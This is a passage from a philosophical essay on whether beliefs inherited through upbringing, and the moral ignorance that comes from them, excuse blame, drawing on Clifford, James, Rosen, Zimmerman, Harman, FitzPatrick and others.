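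Scholars disagree about how seriously to take Clifford's strict rule. Nottelmann and Fessenbecker (2020), in *Honesty and inquiry*, call it a rhetorical flourish and argue that the scheming shipowner is not typical of the people Clifford thought blameworthy. They believe he was mainly concerned with intellectual virtues and how these serve a community. *Reorienting Clifford's evidentialism* (2024) defends the more usual reading, that the evidence is what counts, and bases it on a principle of social trust from Clifford's earlier writings. If Nottelmann and Fessenbecker are right, Clifford might have been fairly lenient with an unquestioning father who was otherwise curious and honest.

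Clifford knew that his judgment would seem harsh on "simple souls" who had never known better. They had grown up with a horror of doubt and had learned that their eternal welfare depended on what they believed. He replied that their case raises a very serious question: "Who hath made Israel to sin?" The phrase echoes the biblical books of Kings, which repeatedly blame King Jeroboam for leading his people into idolatry. Clifford used it to point to whoever had taught the simple souls to fear doubt.

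He did not say that this made them innocent. In his next sentence he sought to "fortify this judgment" with a quotation from Milton, which suggests that he still stood by it. The biblical parallel does not imply their innocence either, since in Kings the Israelites go into exile for the sins that Jeroboam led them into.

If the blame moves to the teachers, it is also hard to say where it should stop. Clifford's overworked artisan's wife, who may pass on to her children beliefs that hold society together or tear it apart, is probably a simple soul herself. The unquestioning father's grandmother likely learned her view of girls from her own grandmother. If everyone who inherited the view can blame whoever taught them, the blame passes back to its founder, as it did for Maimonides. But a view like this one may have no founder, or its founder may have been honestly mistaken.

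### Milton's heretic in the truth

The quotation comes from *Areopagitica* (1644), Milton's pamphlet against a parliamentary order that required authors to obtain a licence before printing. It describes a "heretic in the truth", who believes even true things only on his pastor's word. This nearly reverses Aquinas's definition of a heretic as someone who follows his own mind against the Church.

Milton described a wealthy merchant who wants to be known as religious but finds religion too complicated to manage. He hires a respected clergyman as his agent, as he would in business, and gives him "the whole warehouse of his religion", including the locks and keys. The clergyman becomes the man's religion. He visits in the evening, prays, eats a good supper and stays the night. After breakfast he leaves, and the merchant trades in his shop all day without his religion.

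Milton's merchant is ridiculous because he has decided, as an adult and for his own convenience, to let someone else do his thinking. A child who grows up trusting a pastor has made no such decision. Milton blamed licensing as well as believers. He thought that faith and knowledge need exercise, as limbs do, and that licensing deprived people of that exercise by keeping opposing arguments out of print.

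If Milton and Clifford are right, a person can be at fault for holding a true and decent belief. Suppose the unquestioning father has a neighbour who learned at home that girls need as much schooling as boys. The neighbour has never thought about this belief and could not defend it. On Clifford's strict rule, the neighbour is as much at fault as the father, since his evidence is no better.

Most people would hesitate to blame the neighbour, although they might give him less credit than someone who had worked the matter out. Clifford could reply that the neighbour is merely lucky, and would have believed the opposite had he grown up next door. This seems true, but it also helps the unquestioning father, who would have held the better view if he had been raised in the neighbour's family. The shipowner remains guilty even after a safe voyage because he suspected a danger to other people and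 talked himself out of the suspicion, which neither the father nor the neighbour has done.

### Relying on other people

Clifford allowed that we may believe what someone tells us if we have reasonable grounds for thinking that they are honest, have had the opportunity to know it, and have used that opportunity with good judgment. He gave these conditions in the second part of his essay, which Internet Infidels reprints in full. His rule would be absurd if it forbade believing others, because people learn almost everything they know about history, medicine and distant countries that way.

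For example, Clifford thinks a person who knows no chemistry may believe a chemist who says that mixing certain substances produces another. Chemists learn to be careful, other chemists check their results, and the listener can understand roughly how someone might test the claim. But he thinks nobody should believe the same chemist if he says that an oxygen atom has kept the same weight throughout all time, because no experiment could show that. Clifford would also believe an Arctic explorer who reports the temperature and depth of the sea at a place he has visited. He would not believe an old whaler who says that the ice is 300 feet thick all the way to the Pole, because the whaler had no way to find out.

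The unquestioning father's grandmother is like the whaler. She may have been honest, and she knew how women in the village lived, but if she had never met a woman with a full education, she could not know what girls would do with one. It does not help that everyone in the village agreed with her. Clifford thought that witnesses count for nothing, however many there are, unless at least one of them was in a position to know.

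So Clifford did not object to inherited beliefs as such. He thought that people inherit questions and methods as well as conclusions, and that each generation should use those questions and methods to test the conclusions. His example was the long-held European belief that it was good to give money to any beggar who asked. He held that investigation had since shown that this encouraged idleness, and that people now understood better what it means to help someone. Whether or not he was right about beggars, he expected people to test moral rules too.

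This answers the charge that Clifford's rule forbids trust, but it is a hard standard for children to meet. A boy of six cannot work out whether his grandmother is an authority on the education of women. When he is older he can, but he has thousands of other beliefs from her, and most of them, such as which mushrooms are poisonous, are sound. He needs some reason to examine this one before the others. In Clifford's examples, the reason is usually a doubt or someone's objection, and the unquestioning father has encountered neither.

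### Why it matters to other people

Clifford wrote that the shipowner and the islanders were wrong to believe as they did because, in both cases, one man's belief "was of great importance to other men". *A Social Ethics of Belief*, an essay by the philosopher Mark Satta on Justice Everywhere, argues that this concern for others is more central to Clifford's view than his famous rule about evidence.

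But how much a belief matters to others depends partly on its content. The owner's belief about his ship matters because hundreds of people will drown if it is false. Who holds the belief also matters, since the same belief would be harmless in a clerk who had nothing to do with the voyage. A father's belief that his daughter needs little schooling may well determine what happens to her. If careless belief is wrong because beliefs matter to others, some careless beliefs should be much worse than others, partly because of their content.

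Clifford tried to avoid this by arguing that no belief is insignificant. He thought every belief prepares a person to accept others like it and may one day lead to action. He also had a reason that does not depend on what the belief says. A thief may do no harm by taking money from someone who will never miss it, but he makes himself dishonest. In the same way, each time people believe something carelessly, they become more credulous, and a society of credulous people loses the habit of testing what it hears.

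This is a claim about psychology, and Clifford offered little evidence for it. Oliveira's *Clifford, William Kingdon* (2021) reports two counterexamples from later philosophers. Susan Haack described a shopper who believes without good evidence that the apples she has picked are the best in the supermarket. Richard Feldman described a patient whose chances of survival improve if she believes, against the evidence, that she will probably recover. Neither woman seems a danger to society. The shopper may demand as much evidence as anyone else when she chooses a doctor. Since all children accept most of what their parents tell them, doing so can hardly ruin a person's judgment permanently.

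Another way to save the rule is to let a belief's content affect how much evidence it needs. Basu (2023) defends a view of this kind, known as moral encroachment, in the survey *The Ethics of Belief*. Suppose that most of the Black people at a country club are staff. A visitor who sees a Black man there may have fairly good statistical grounds for thinking he works at the club. On Basu's view, these grounds would be enough for an ordinary belief but not for this one, because a mistake would do moral harm.

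The example also shows how a person could follow Clifford's advice and still go wrong. In a village where no girl has ever stayed at school, a careful observer will find that women there do not use much education. As Basu says of racism, an unjust world can make the evidence favour unjust beliefs. Under moral encroachment, the observer would need more evidence, but only because of what they believe about girls. There is a further dispute about whether some beliefs wrong people by their content alone.

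### James on upbringing and live options

Clifford recognised that people investigate a belief less fairly once they hold it, but he still thought they had a duty to test it. In *The Will to Believe* (1896), the American philosopher William James pointed to a further obstacle, that some ideas never seem credible to a person at all. He called a hypothesis live if it seems a real possibility to the person considering it, and dead if it does not. An invitation to believe in the Mahdi, the redeemer whom many Muslims expect, meant nothing to his American audience, but an Arab who did not follow the Mahdi might still take it seriously. James thought that upbringing has a lot to do with which hypotheses are live for a person. He told his listeners that, "trained as you are", they would find some appeal in both Christianity and agnosticism.

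James listed fear, hope, prejudice, imitation and "the circumpressure of our caste and set" among the causes of belief. He said that he and everyone in his audience believed in molecules, democracy and Protestant Christianity "for no reasons worthy of the name". They believed because these opinions had prestige, and nearly all of them were satisfied if they could recite a few arguments when challenged. He thought Clifford was no different, because Clifford complained that Christians had insufficient evidence but, according to James, had never treated Christianity as a real possibility.

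If this is right, hearing the case against a belief may matter little. The informed father may have listened politely to the teacher while the idea that girls need as much school as boys remained a dead hypothesis to him, as the Mahdi was to James's audience. He may have answered her with an argument he already had ready, as people often do. His belief would then be closer to the unquestioning father's than it seems, and his upbringing would explain why.

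James defended a right to let feeling decide what to believe only when both options are live, the choice is unavoidable and momentous, and evidence cannot settle the question. The shipowner's question may have met the first three conditions, but he could have settled it by having someone inspect the hull. Much of what the fathers believe about girls is also open to evidence, so James's permission does not cover those beliefs.

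William James wrote that a hypothesis is usually dead for us, meaning that we cannot take it seriously, because of something our "willing nature" did earlier. He did not say that upbringing excuses us for this. His account might suggest that we are partly responsible, but he counted imitation and the pressure of one's social set as part of that nature, and a child has little control over either. Clifford could still reasonably insist that the informed father try harder to imagine that the teacher is right, but he would have to admit that this is much harder for some people than for others.

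### Same content, different belief

Nottelmann and Peels defend the importance of origin in another way, by asking what exactly people blame someone for when they blame them for a belief. They start from the educated racist, a stock character in this literature. She is convinced that members of some ethnic group are inferior, although she has met overwhelming evidence to the contrary and has had every chance to change her mind. If anyone is blameworthy for a belief, she is. Their argument combines this judgment with two general principles, which they call Contrast and Control, and with the usual assumption that beliefs differ only in content:

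1. Contrast: if a person is to blame for something, she is to blame for doing it *rather than not doing it*. It would be strange to blame Jane for stealing a bicycle but not for stealing it rather than leaving it alone.
2. Control: a person is to blame for doing something rather than not doing it only if she could have brought it about that she did not do it. Otherwise we would be holding her to an alternative she never had.
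3. A person's belief is the same belief whenever its content is the same.
4. It follows that a person is to blame for a belief only if she could have avoided believing that content.

The case of the bigot and the radio is meant to show that this conclusion is false. Without her prejudice, the bigot would have listened to the criminologist on the radio and formed the same belief about the ethnic group. Nottelmann and Peels put her in a prison where she can neither leave nor turn the radio off, and stipulate that she cannot help listening to such programmes or trusting such experts. She will therefore end up with a belief that has this content whatever she does. The fourth step implies that she is blameless, but she actually formed her belief out of prejudice, not by listening to the radio.

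We must therefore reject one of the first three steps, and Nottelmann and Peels reject the third. They say that people are to blame for "belief-particulars", and that at least part of a belief-particular's causal history is essential to it. She could have avoided the belief-particular based on prejudice, so both principles allow us to blame her for it.

They leave open which parts of a belief's history matter. On a view they find in Clifford, what matters is whether the belief ends up resting on good enough evidence, so someone who comes across excellent evidence after years of laziness is blameless. Peels holds instead that the laziness can still make the belief blameworthy. So even if the argument works, it does not establish whether inheriting a belief is a fault, an excuse or neither.

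One may also reject Control, as David Owens does. The radio case is modelled on examples that Harry Frankfurt used in 1969 to argue that people can be responsible for what they could not have avoided. A follower of Frankfurt would say that the bigot is to blame for believing what she does, and that we don't need a second kind of belief to explain why. Nottelmann and Peels answer that we would then be blaming her for believing this content rather than not believing it, although she could not have failed to believe it. To avoid that conclusion, we would have to give up Contrast as well.

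How serious a drawback this is depends on what blame is for. If blame is a complaint that someone should have reached a different opinion, it does seem unfair when no other opinion was possible. But if blame responds to what a belief reveals about the person, as Hieronymi thinks, the radio makes little difference, because the bigot's reasoning reveals the same thing with or without it. Björnsson, who is unconvinced by Peels's treatment of such cases, would allow the kind of blame his chess player directs at her own poor judgment. He says such blame need not involve guilt or indignation, but that seems too mild for the bigot, whose mistake is more than a lapse of skill.

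Her mistake is worse because it came from bigotry. Another prisoner might decide on a whim that people born in spring commit more crimes than people born in autumn. Her belief would be just as badly founded, and she too would have believed the radio if she had been listening. She would be silly, but few people would blame her the way they blame the bigot. Both women jumped to a conclusion, but the bigot did so out of contempt for a group of people. So the history that makes the bigot's belief blameworthy includes an attitude with its own content.

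Someone who thinks blame should follow a belief's origin might reply that bigotry is a kind of ill will rather than a belief. Jorge Garcia has proposed a similar account of racism. Mills (2003), in *"Heart" Attack*, objects that Garcia's account tacitly relies on beliefs and that people can be racist without ill will. Even if Garcia is right, it is hard to explain what makes ill will racist without mentioning how the person who feels it thinks of its targets.

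Nottelmann and Peels do not say how the woman in the prison became prejudiced, but they do say that if her bigotry were pathological and inescapable, wonder or even pity would be more fitting than resentment. She might also have absorbed it from her parents before she was old enough to question it. Someone who thinks blame depends on a belief's origin would then have to consider the origin of her prejudice too, and might have to excuse her as a victim of her upbringing. One could still blame her on the grounds that contempt for other people is bad however a person acquires it, but that would be judging her prejudice by its content.

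## Does moral ignorance that comes from upbringing excuse?

Anyone who excuses the bigot as a victim of her upbringing has to explain why an upbringing should excuse anyone. Michael Zimmerman (1997) and Gideon Rosen (2003, 2004) gave an argument that would explain why. They start from the ordinary excuse "I didn't know" and conclude that people are to blame for much less than we usually think. Their argument is about blame for actions, such as taking a daughter out of school, but it also bears on beliefs, because both think that someone who acts on a mistaken moral belief is to blame for the action only if they are to blame for holding the belief.

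### The regress

*Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (Harman 2011) introduces Rosen's argument with an example in which Anne spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee, thinking it is sugar. If Anne is not to blame for thinking it was sugar, she is not to blame for poisoning Bill. She might be to blame if she had ignored a warning on the jar. Her responsibility for the poisoning would then derive from her responsibility for ignoring the warning, as in the case of the hospital worker who could have refilled the oxygen bottles.

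Rosen and Zimmerman apply the same reasoning to every kind of ignorance:

1. If a person does wrong without knowing that it is wrong, they are to blame only if they are to blame for not knowing.
2. People cannot simply decide what to believe. So they are to blame for not knowing only if their ignorance results from an earlier breach of a duty of inquiry, and they are to blame for that breach.
3. When they breached the duty, they either knew that they were doing wrong or did not know.
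4. If they knew, the breach was a case of clear-eyed akrasia, and they can be to blame for it and for what came of it.
5. If they did not know, they are to blame for the breach only if they are to blame for this further ignorance, which must come from a still earlier breach.
6. This cannot go back for ever. Either the series ends in clear-eyed akrasia, or the person is not to blame at all.

The duties of inquiry in this argument are modest, such as asking questions, taking careful notes, and stopping to think. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, gives the example of Ed, who wanders onto private land while walking in the woods. Ed has been watching for signs but has missed them. He could have looked up the boundaries at the municipal office beforehand, but nobody expects walkers to do that. If someone had put a map of the boundaries in his backpack without telling him, he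 could find out easily, but he still wouldn't be to blame, because he would have no reason to look. Rosen judges Ed by whether he neglected something he was required to do.

In another of Rosen's examples, a surgeon orders type B blood for a type A patient because she forgot to double-check his chart. She was not thinking about the chart at the time, so Rosen counts her as ignorant that she should be checking it. In his view, she is to blame only for some earlier fault, such as knowing that she was forgetful and deciding not to ask a colleague to remind her. If nobody could have foreseen the lapse, she is blameless.

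The case of the minister who left his report unread raised the same regress, which Peels stops by appealing to dormant beliefs. Zimmerman replies that a belief can make someone blameworthy only if it plays a part in their reasons for acting, and that a belief they are not thinking about plays no part in those reasons. This seems too strict. A man may go to the park both because he needs a break and because he believes his friends often go there, even if he isn't thinking about his friends. But even if Peels is right about the minister and the surgeon, his answer helps little with moral ignorance that comes from upbringing, because someone who grew up thinking a practice was fine usually has no dormant belief that it is wrong.

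### The slaveholder and the father

Rosen's main example of such a person is a lord in ancient Sumer. He buys and sells people who defaulted on their debts or were captured in battle. He confines them, makes them work without pay, and separates families when it suits him. Everyone he knows thinks being a slave is a misfortune, like being sick, but nobody has ever suggested that owning slaves is wrong. As Harman points out, this kind of slavery did not rest on a belief that some group was inferior. The lord might therefore know all the relevant facts and be ignorant only of the moral principle.

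The lord acts wrongly but does not know it, so by the first step of the argument he is to blame only if he is to blame for his ignorance. Rosen supposes that he has been as careful, reflective and concerned to do right as anyone could reasonably expect. He has not ignored any arguments against slavery, because nobody has offered him one. Rosen thinks it would have taken a moral genius to see that a practice everyone accepted was wrong. The lord has therefore breached no duty of inquiry, and there is nothing earlier to blame him for.

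Rosen considers whether we excuse the lord only because he lived so long ago. He imagines explorers discovering a traditional slaveholding society today, and thinks its slaveholders would have the same excuse. We could still condemn what they did and regret the history that made such ignorance possible.

His other example is Smith, an ordinary American father in about 1952. Smith encourages his sons to go to college and saves money for it, but does neither for his daughters. If someone had asked him why, he would have said "because they're girls", as though that settled it. He has no theory about women's brains and is not relying on religion. His parents brought him up to believe this, and everyone he takes seriously agrees. Smith is very like the unquestioning father, except that his daughters miss college rather than school.

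Rosen thinks that Smith treats his daughters unfairly but is not to blame for it. It took activists and thinkers of genius decades to persuade people that sex does not matter in this way, and Smith was not reckless, negligent or stupid in failing to work it out for himself. If his daughters reproach him years later, he ought to apologise and make amends, and it would be unseemly to argue. But Rosen thinks he would have a good defence, that he acted reasonably given everything people could expect him to have known. He should feel what Bernard Williams called agent-regret, the distress of a careful driver who injures a pedestrian through no fault of their own. Rosen thinks Smith's daughters have to forgive him, just as the pedestrian has to forgive the driver.

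Rosen sees that the comparison with the driver is imperfect, because Smith did treat his daughters as less deserving, so he also compares Smith to a man who hits an old woman after someone has drugged him against his will. But the drug destroys the man's self-control, and when it wears off he is himself again. Smith had full control of himself and acted on a settled opinion for years. He also had more reason to question that opinion than the Sumerian lord did. By 1952 American women had had the vote for over thirty years and many had been to college, so Smith did not need to be a genius to wonder whether his daughters might go too.

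The excuse also covers people who have thought carefully. Rosen supposes that President Truman was wrong to order the bombing of Hiroshima but had weighed the moral considerations on both sides as thoroughly as so grave a decision required. In that case, Rosen says, Truman is not to blame. The informed father would also be blameless if he gave the teacher's case the attention it deserved and still reached the wrong answer. So Rosen's argument applies equally to default and examined beliefs, and it excuses each father unless he at some point knowingly neglected to inquire.

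### How far the excuse spreads

If the argument excuses Smith, it also excuses people who do much worse things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes John, who deliberately starts a treadmill while Mary is on it, so that she falls and breaks her arm. John grew up in a society where people think men may hurt women who threaten their manhood. If Rosen and Zimmerman are right, John is to blame only if his ignorance comes from something like a knowing refusal to question what he had learned.

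Rosen extends the argument to people who know that they are doing wrong but don't much care. In his example, Bonnie steals a taxi from a parent who has been waiting in the rain with two small children. She knows that she has no right to it, but she is in a hurry and thinks their interests count for very little. Rosen suggests that she too is ignorant, because she does not know how much those interests matter. Her neurologist then reveals that Bonnie was an ordinary, considerate person a month ago, but a rare virus has since rewired her brain and changed her sense of what counts as a reason. She can still reason perfectly well, and has gone through the arguments for morality from Plato to Kant and found none convincing. Rosen concludes that she is not to blame for her ignorance or for stealing the taxi.

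Rosen then suggests that whatever normally causes bad character is like the virus in every relevant way. It works without the person's consent and mostly without their noticing. Upbringing seems to fit this description. But Rosen admits that he has only asserted the likeness, and the comparison leaves out how hard Bonnie has tried to find out whether she is wrong. She has read Kant to check, which few selfish people have done. Rosen could answer that they don't have to, since nobody has a duty to rethink the foundations of morality every time they act. This is true, but an ordinary selfish man could check without going back to the foundations, by asking himself how he would feel if someone took his taxi.

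On this view, people are originally to blame only when they do wrong while fully aware that they should not. Zimmerman himself calls the view "pretty radical" in a book quoted by Philosophy News. He and Levy think that people rarely neglect to inquire while fully aware that they ought to. Rosen went further in 2004 and argued that we can never be confident that an act was akratic, because people whose resolve weakens often talk themselves into thinking that the tempting option is reasonable after all. He concluded that we should suspend judgment about blame in every case.

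In *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, FitzPatrick (2008) finds this last claim easy to reject. He says he often eats chocolate ice cream knowing perfectly well that he shouldn't, given his cholesterol. People also feel guilty while doing something, which is fairly good evidence that they think it wrong, and some admit it afterwards. But as FitzPatrick recognises, this only justifies blaming people who knew better. It doesn't affect the excuse for Smith and the slaveholder.

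### Doubt and forgetting

Alexander Guerrero objected in 2007 that being unsure is different from being mistaken. Harman illustrates the point by changing the story of the poisoned coffee. Alice thinks the powder is either sugar or cyanide, with equal odds, and she puts it in Bob's coffee anyway. She does not know that it is cyanide, so she is ignorant. But we can blame her for poisoning Bob without asking whether she is to blame for being unsure. Rosen later accepted this for cases like hers.

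Guerrero applied the idea to moral questions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* quotes his principle, "Don't Know, Don't Kill". If someone knows that they don't know whether a living thing has significant moral status, they are to blame for killing it, unless they believe that something of real moral importance compels them to. He had eating meat in mind, but the encyclopedia also applies the principle to the German policemen who shot Jewish women and children at Józefów in 1942. Under it, a policeman who was merely uncertain whether his victims mattered morally would be to blame, however he became uncertain.

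To keep his principle, Rosen suggested that even if Alice doesn't know that the powder is cyanide, she knows that it is wrong to take such a risk with someone's life, so she is not ignorant in the way that excuses. Harman replies that a person can also be unsure whether taking a particular risk is wrong, and that such a person still seems blameworthy for taking it.

A father who has begun to wonder whether his daughter needs school as much as his son does, but takes her out of school anyway, is in much the same position as Alice. His upbringing may explain why he is only wondering, but it does not excuse him for risking her future. Smith has no such doubts, so Guerrero's objection does not apply to him if he firmly believes he is treating his daughters properly.

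Smith's case is less clear if he has no opinion on the matter. Rosen describes both Smith and the slaveholder as people who never think about whether they are doing wrong. Harman changes the examples to give them an implicit belief that what they do is permissible, since Guerrero holds that merely lacking the belief that an act is wrong is no excuse. The result is odd because, according to Nottelmann and Peels, a tacit belief that all was well made the beach-going minister blameworthy. Here a similar belief would help excuse Smith, and he would be worse off without it. But the example of Alice does not support blaming someone to whom the question has never occurred, because she knew there was a danger.

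Harman uses the difference between ignorance and false belief to attack the regress at another point. A doctor forgets to check a patient's chart for allergies, prescribes a common antibiotic, and the patient dies. Rosen would treat the doctor as ignorant because she wasn't thinking about the chart. But she believes that doctors should always check, so she has no false belief that it is all right not to. If only false beliefs excuse, Rosen has given no reason to think that the doctor is blameless. Most people who neglect to inquire are like her and simply fail to think of it, rather than believing it unnecessary. If we can blame them directly for that failure, the regress stops early.

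One could object that the doctor must vaguely believe she is doing nothing wrong at the moment. Harman answers that we should consider everything the doctor knows, including that she is giving a drug, that she has not checked the chart, and that she ought to check it. This seems right about the doctor, but it gives us less reason to blame the unquestioning father, who has never learned that he ought to check his beliefs about girls.

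### Mr Potter's vices

FitzPatrick argues that people can be to blame for not inquiring further even if they sincerely think they have inquired enough. His example is Mr Potter, the banker in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who is ready to ruin the local savings association and the poor families who depend on it. Potter thinks his methods are aggressive but permissible. FitzPatrick imagines that he learned this from an equally ruthless father, who taught him that deeper reflection was for "sissies and philosophers". Rosen's argument seems to excuse Potter, because there may never have been a time when he knew he ought to think harder about morality and decided not to.

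FitzPatrick thinks we should ask instead what Potter could reasonably have been expected to do about his ignorance. Potter had a good general education and has lived for years in the same town as the Baileys, who run the savings association and disagree with him about almost everything. He could have listened to them, but he dismissed their views as socialist out of arrogance, complacency and a lack of curiosity, and he spent his time with people who shared his opinions and interests. FitzPatrick concludes that people are to blame for their ignorance if, given their abilities and opportunities, they could reasonably have been expected to avoid or correct it, and they failed to because of such vices.

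Harman thinks Rosen would reply that an arrogant or dismissive person falsely believes that other people's views are not worth taking seriously. If that belief were true, Potter would be right to ignore the Baileys, since nobody has time to consider every objection. So his failure to listen comes from further ignorance, and we have to ask whether he is to blame for that ignorance. Harman finds FitzPatrick's judgment about Potter compelling but thinks the two philosophers have reached a standoff.

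But FitzPatrick also argues that Potter would never rely on a single firm of analysts to forecast interest rates, especially if the firm had a stake in the answer. Potter knows that people should test their opinions against opposing ones, but he doesn't apply this to morality. Levy objected in 2009 that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could decide to do by reasoning from what they already believe, and Potter believes that he has nothing to learn from the Baileys. But Potter's own standards in business give him a reason to be suspicious of moral opinions that happen to make him rich, and he could see this without adopting anyone else's values.

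The same question applies to the unquestioning father. Suppose he is a farmer who would check a cow's teeth before buying it, even if his grandmother vouched for it. He too knows how to check things, but he hasn't checked what she told him about girls. Potter, however, repeatedly heard the Baileys' objections and brushed them aside, while nobody has objected to the father's view. It seems harsh to call the father incurious for not questioning one of his thousands of inherited beliefs.

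Potter's vices may come from his childhood. FitzPatrick replies that healthy adults in an open society keep shaping their characters through their choices, so Potter became responsible for his arrogance by indulging it. FitzPatrick still excuses some people because of their upbringing. Indoctrination can be so extreme that nobody could expect its victim to see past it, and in some societies the relevant moral knowledge may not have been within reasonable reach. He also excuses mistakes about questions that are hard even for careful thinkers. He admits he has no general way to tell when these excuses stop applying.

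Harman thinks FitzPatrick has underestimated how many moral questions are hard. She describes a businessman who is troubled when his brother calls his methods ruthless. He discusses the criticism with his brother at length, asks other people, and concludes that the economy does better when companies maximise their profits. In her view, he is as wrong as Potter, but he has not been arrogant or lazy. If the informed father discussed girls' schooling with the teacher in the same way, FitzPatrick would have no vice to blame him for.

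### Capacities that people do not use

In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy argues that ignorance can be culpable without coming from a vice. He thinks the regress depends on a mistaken idea of control, on which people directly control only what they do intentionally and knowingly. That would mean people never directly control their ignorance, since nobody remembers or notices something by deciding to. Rudy proposes that people directly control something if they have the abilities needed to bring it about and a fair opportunity to use them, even if they don't use those abilities and aren't aware that they are failing to.

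The surgeon was able to remember to check the chart, and nothing prevented her. On Rudy's account, she is directly to blame for forgetting, and derivatively to blame for not knowing the patient's blood type. We don't have to find an earlier moment when she knowingly cut corners. He suggests assuming that normal adults have the relevant abilities and opportunities until we find evidence that they don't. The surgeon might, for example, have a neurological disease that affects her memory, or be exhausted at the end of her third twelve-hour shift in a row. Rudy also thinks that people who do wrong in ignorance are less to blame than those who do it knowingly.

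He admits he has no decisive argument against Rosen and Zimmerman's idea of control. He offers people who want to avoid their conclusion an account of control that lets them do so. Someone who finds their conclusion plausible could say that the surgeon merely had bad luck, since she did nothing different that morning than on a hundred mornings when she remembered.

Rudy limits his account to ignorance of facts, but one could try to extend it to the fathers. The surgeon only had to remember to check charts, which she already knew she should do, while the unquestioning father would have to reach a moral view he has never held. He may have the abilities this takes, since he can imagine what other people feel and can see that his daughter likes her lessons and her brother hates his. Whether he has had a fair opportunity to reach that view depends on how far his upbringing has affected what he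 notices. If he learned early that what girls enjoy at school does not matter, his upbringing might interfere with his judgment much as exhaustion interferes with the surgeon's memory.

If so, an upbringing could excuse people to the degree that it made it hard for them to see what was wrong. This is more believable than a rule that excuses everyone who never knowingly neglected to inquire. But it requires us to distinguish someone who could not easily have noticed a wrong from someone who could have and didn't, and the two may look the same from the outside.

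### Ignorance of facts and ignorance of morality

These replies mostly accept that moral ignorance would excuse if the person were not to blame for it. Other philosophers agree that blameless ignorance of the facts excuses, as it does Anne, but deny that blameless moral ignorance does. Alvarez and Littlejohn (2017), in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, call this the Asymmetry Thesis. Their example is Ayn, who exploits her workers. She knows what she demands of them and how badly it affects them, but she doesn't know that it is wrong. Alvarez and Littlejohn think we can blame her because she fails to respond to what matters morally, whether or not she thinks it matters. They find it strange to say that a man who extorts money from vulnerable people is to blame if he considers this immoral but not if he considers it fine.

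Alvarez and Littlejohn also ask why anyone should accept the first step of the regress, that people are to blame for what they do in ignorance only if they are to blame for the ignorance. People can be to blame for an act without being to blame for the condition they were in when they acted. Nobody is to blame for having been born after Moses died, yet people born since then are to blame for many things. Rosen and Zimmerman therefore need to explain why moral ignorance is different. Alvarez and Littlejohn think any explanation would have to assume that blame requires moral knowledge, which is the point in dispute.

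Harman makes a similar objection to the way Rosen uses cases like Anne's. Anne doesn't know that her act is wrong, but she also doesn't know the facts that make it wrong, such as that she is giving Bill poison. The slaveholder knows that he is forcing people to work and separating them from their children. Anne's innocence may depend on her not knowing such facts, so her case cannot show that he is innocent too.

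Rosen can still appeal to fairness, since he thinks it is unfair to blame someone for an act if they blamelessly saw no strong moral reason against it. This argument has some force for the Sumerian lord, because we would be demanding that he act on a reason he had no way to appreciate. Critics such as Matthew Talbert reply that it is not unfair to resent someone who knowingly hurts you and thinks your objections don't count, even if they could not have learned to think otherwise.

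Two men take their daughters out of school. One man's parents taught him that too much study makes girls ill. The other's parents taught him that a daughter's future matters less than a son's. The first man may love his daughter as much as any father does and be mistaken only about what is good for her. The second knows what his daughter will lose and gives it little weight. Upbringing can excuse only the first man only if blame depends on how much people care about what is at stake for others, even when they learned as children to care so little. People who excuse the first man but not the second therefore have to accept that some people are to blame partly because of bad constitutive luck, meaning bad luck in the kind of person they have become.

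One could also defend the asymmetry by saying that moral truths, unlike facts about medicine or poison, are within everyone's reach. Aquinas thought something like this when he refused to excuse the adulterer who did not know God's law. Rosen answers that a truth can be within reach of reason and still be very hard to find. Any rational person could in principle have proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but nobody blames the great mathematicians who failed to prove it before Andrew Wiles did. FitzPatrick adds that people may not be to blame for failing to know something they ought to know. A doctor ought to know about a side effect described in a medical journal, but she has an excuse if her nurse threw the journal away before she saw it.

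It can be hard to tell whether a person's ignorance is moral or factual. Paul Benson has argued that slavery itself hid from aristocrats like Aristotle much of the evidence that enslaved people could reason as well as anyone. If so, some slaveholders were partly ignorant of facts. A mixture of the two can also count against a person. The man who thinks that study makes girls ill may have believed it so readily because he did not much care whether it was true.

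Mason (2015) takes a position between the two sides. Much like Rosen and Zimmerman, she thinks ordinary blameworthiness requires moral knowledge and rests on akrasia. But she also describes an "objective blameworthiness" that applies to morally ignorant people whose ignorance shows bad will. Unfortunate formative circumstances can undermine this second kind. Smith would then not be blameworthy in the ordinary sense, and his upbringing might also free him from objective blame, even if he did treat his daughters with too little concern.

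### The narrower conclusion

Harman asks how much of Rosen's argument is left if we accept the points about uncertainty, neglect and people who don't want to know. She formulates what she calls the Narrower Conclusion. A person who acts wrongly is blameless if all four of these conditions hold:

- (a) they act while believing something false;
- (b) the act would be permissible if the belief were true;
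- (c) the false belief did not result from mismanagement of their beliefs, such as failing to ask or reflect when they should have;
- (d) the false belief is not a case of motivated ignorance, in which a person fails to see something because they don't want to see it.

This version no longer implies that all blame begins in clear-eyed akrasia. It does not excuse people who are merely unsure, like Alice, or people like the father who leaves the room when the teacher arrives. It also does not excuse Potter if he mismanaged his beliefs, whether or not he realised it. Condition (c) is stricter than FitzPatrick's view requires, since someone might mismanage their beliefs without being to blame for it.

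Condition (d) may exclude many of the people whom Rosen hoped to excuse. Michele Moody-Adams points out that whole groups can fail to see that a practice is wrong because they benefit from it. The Sumerian lord lived off the work of his slaves, and Smith's opinion of girls saved him the cost of sending his daughters to college. These benefits don't prove that either man's ignorance was motivated, since people also inherit beliefs that happen to suit them, but Rosen's descriptions don't rule it out.

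The unquestioning father meets the conditions if he believes, at least tacitly, that he is treating his daughter properly, has thought about right and wrong as much as people ordinarily do, and has no wish to avoid the truth. The informed father also meets them if he considered the teacher's case fairly and was honestly unconvinced. He had to do more to be excused, because he had an objection to deal with, but under this conclusion he is then excused as fully as a man who met the conditions without hearing one.

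Harman formulates this conclusion to reject it, because she thinks it still excuses far too many people. In one of her examples, a man who grew up in a Mafia family believes that he owes deep loyalty to it and nothing to anyone else. He kills a shopkeeper who won't pay for protection. He knows that other people disagree with him but thinks they have been fooled about their duties. In another example, a man organises a campaign against same-sex marriage after thinking long and seriously about it and concluding that homosexuality is wrong. Harman stipulates that neither man has mismanaged his beliefs or is avoiding the truth. She thinks both are still plainly to blame.

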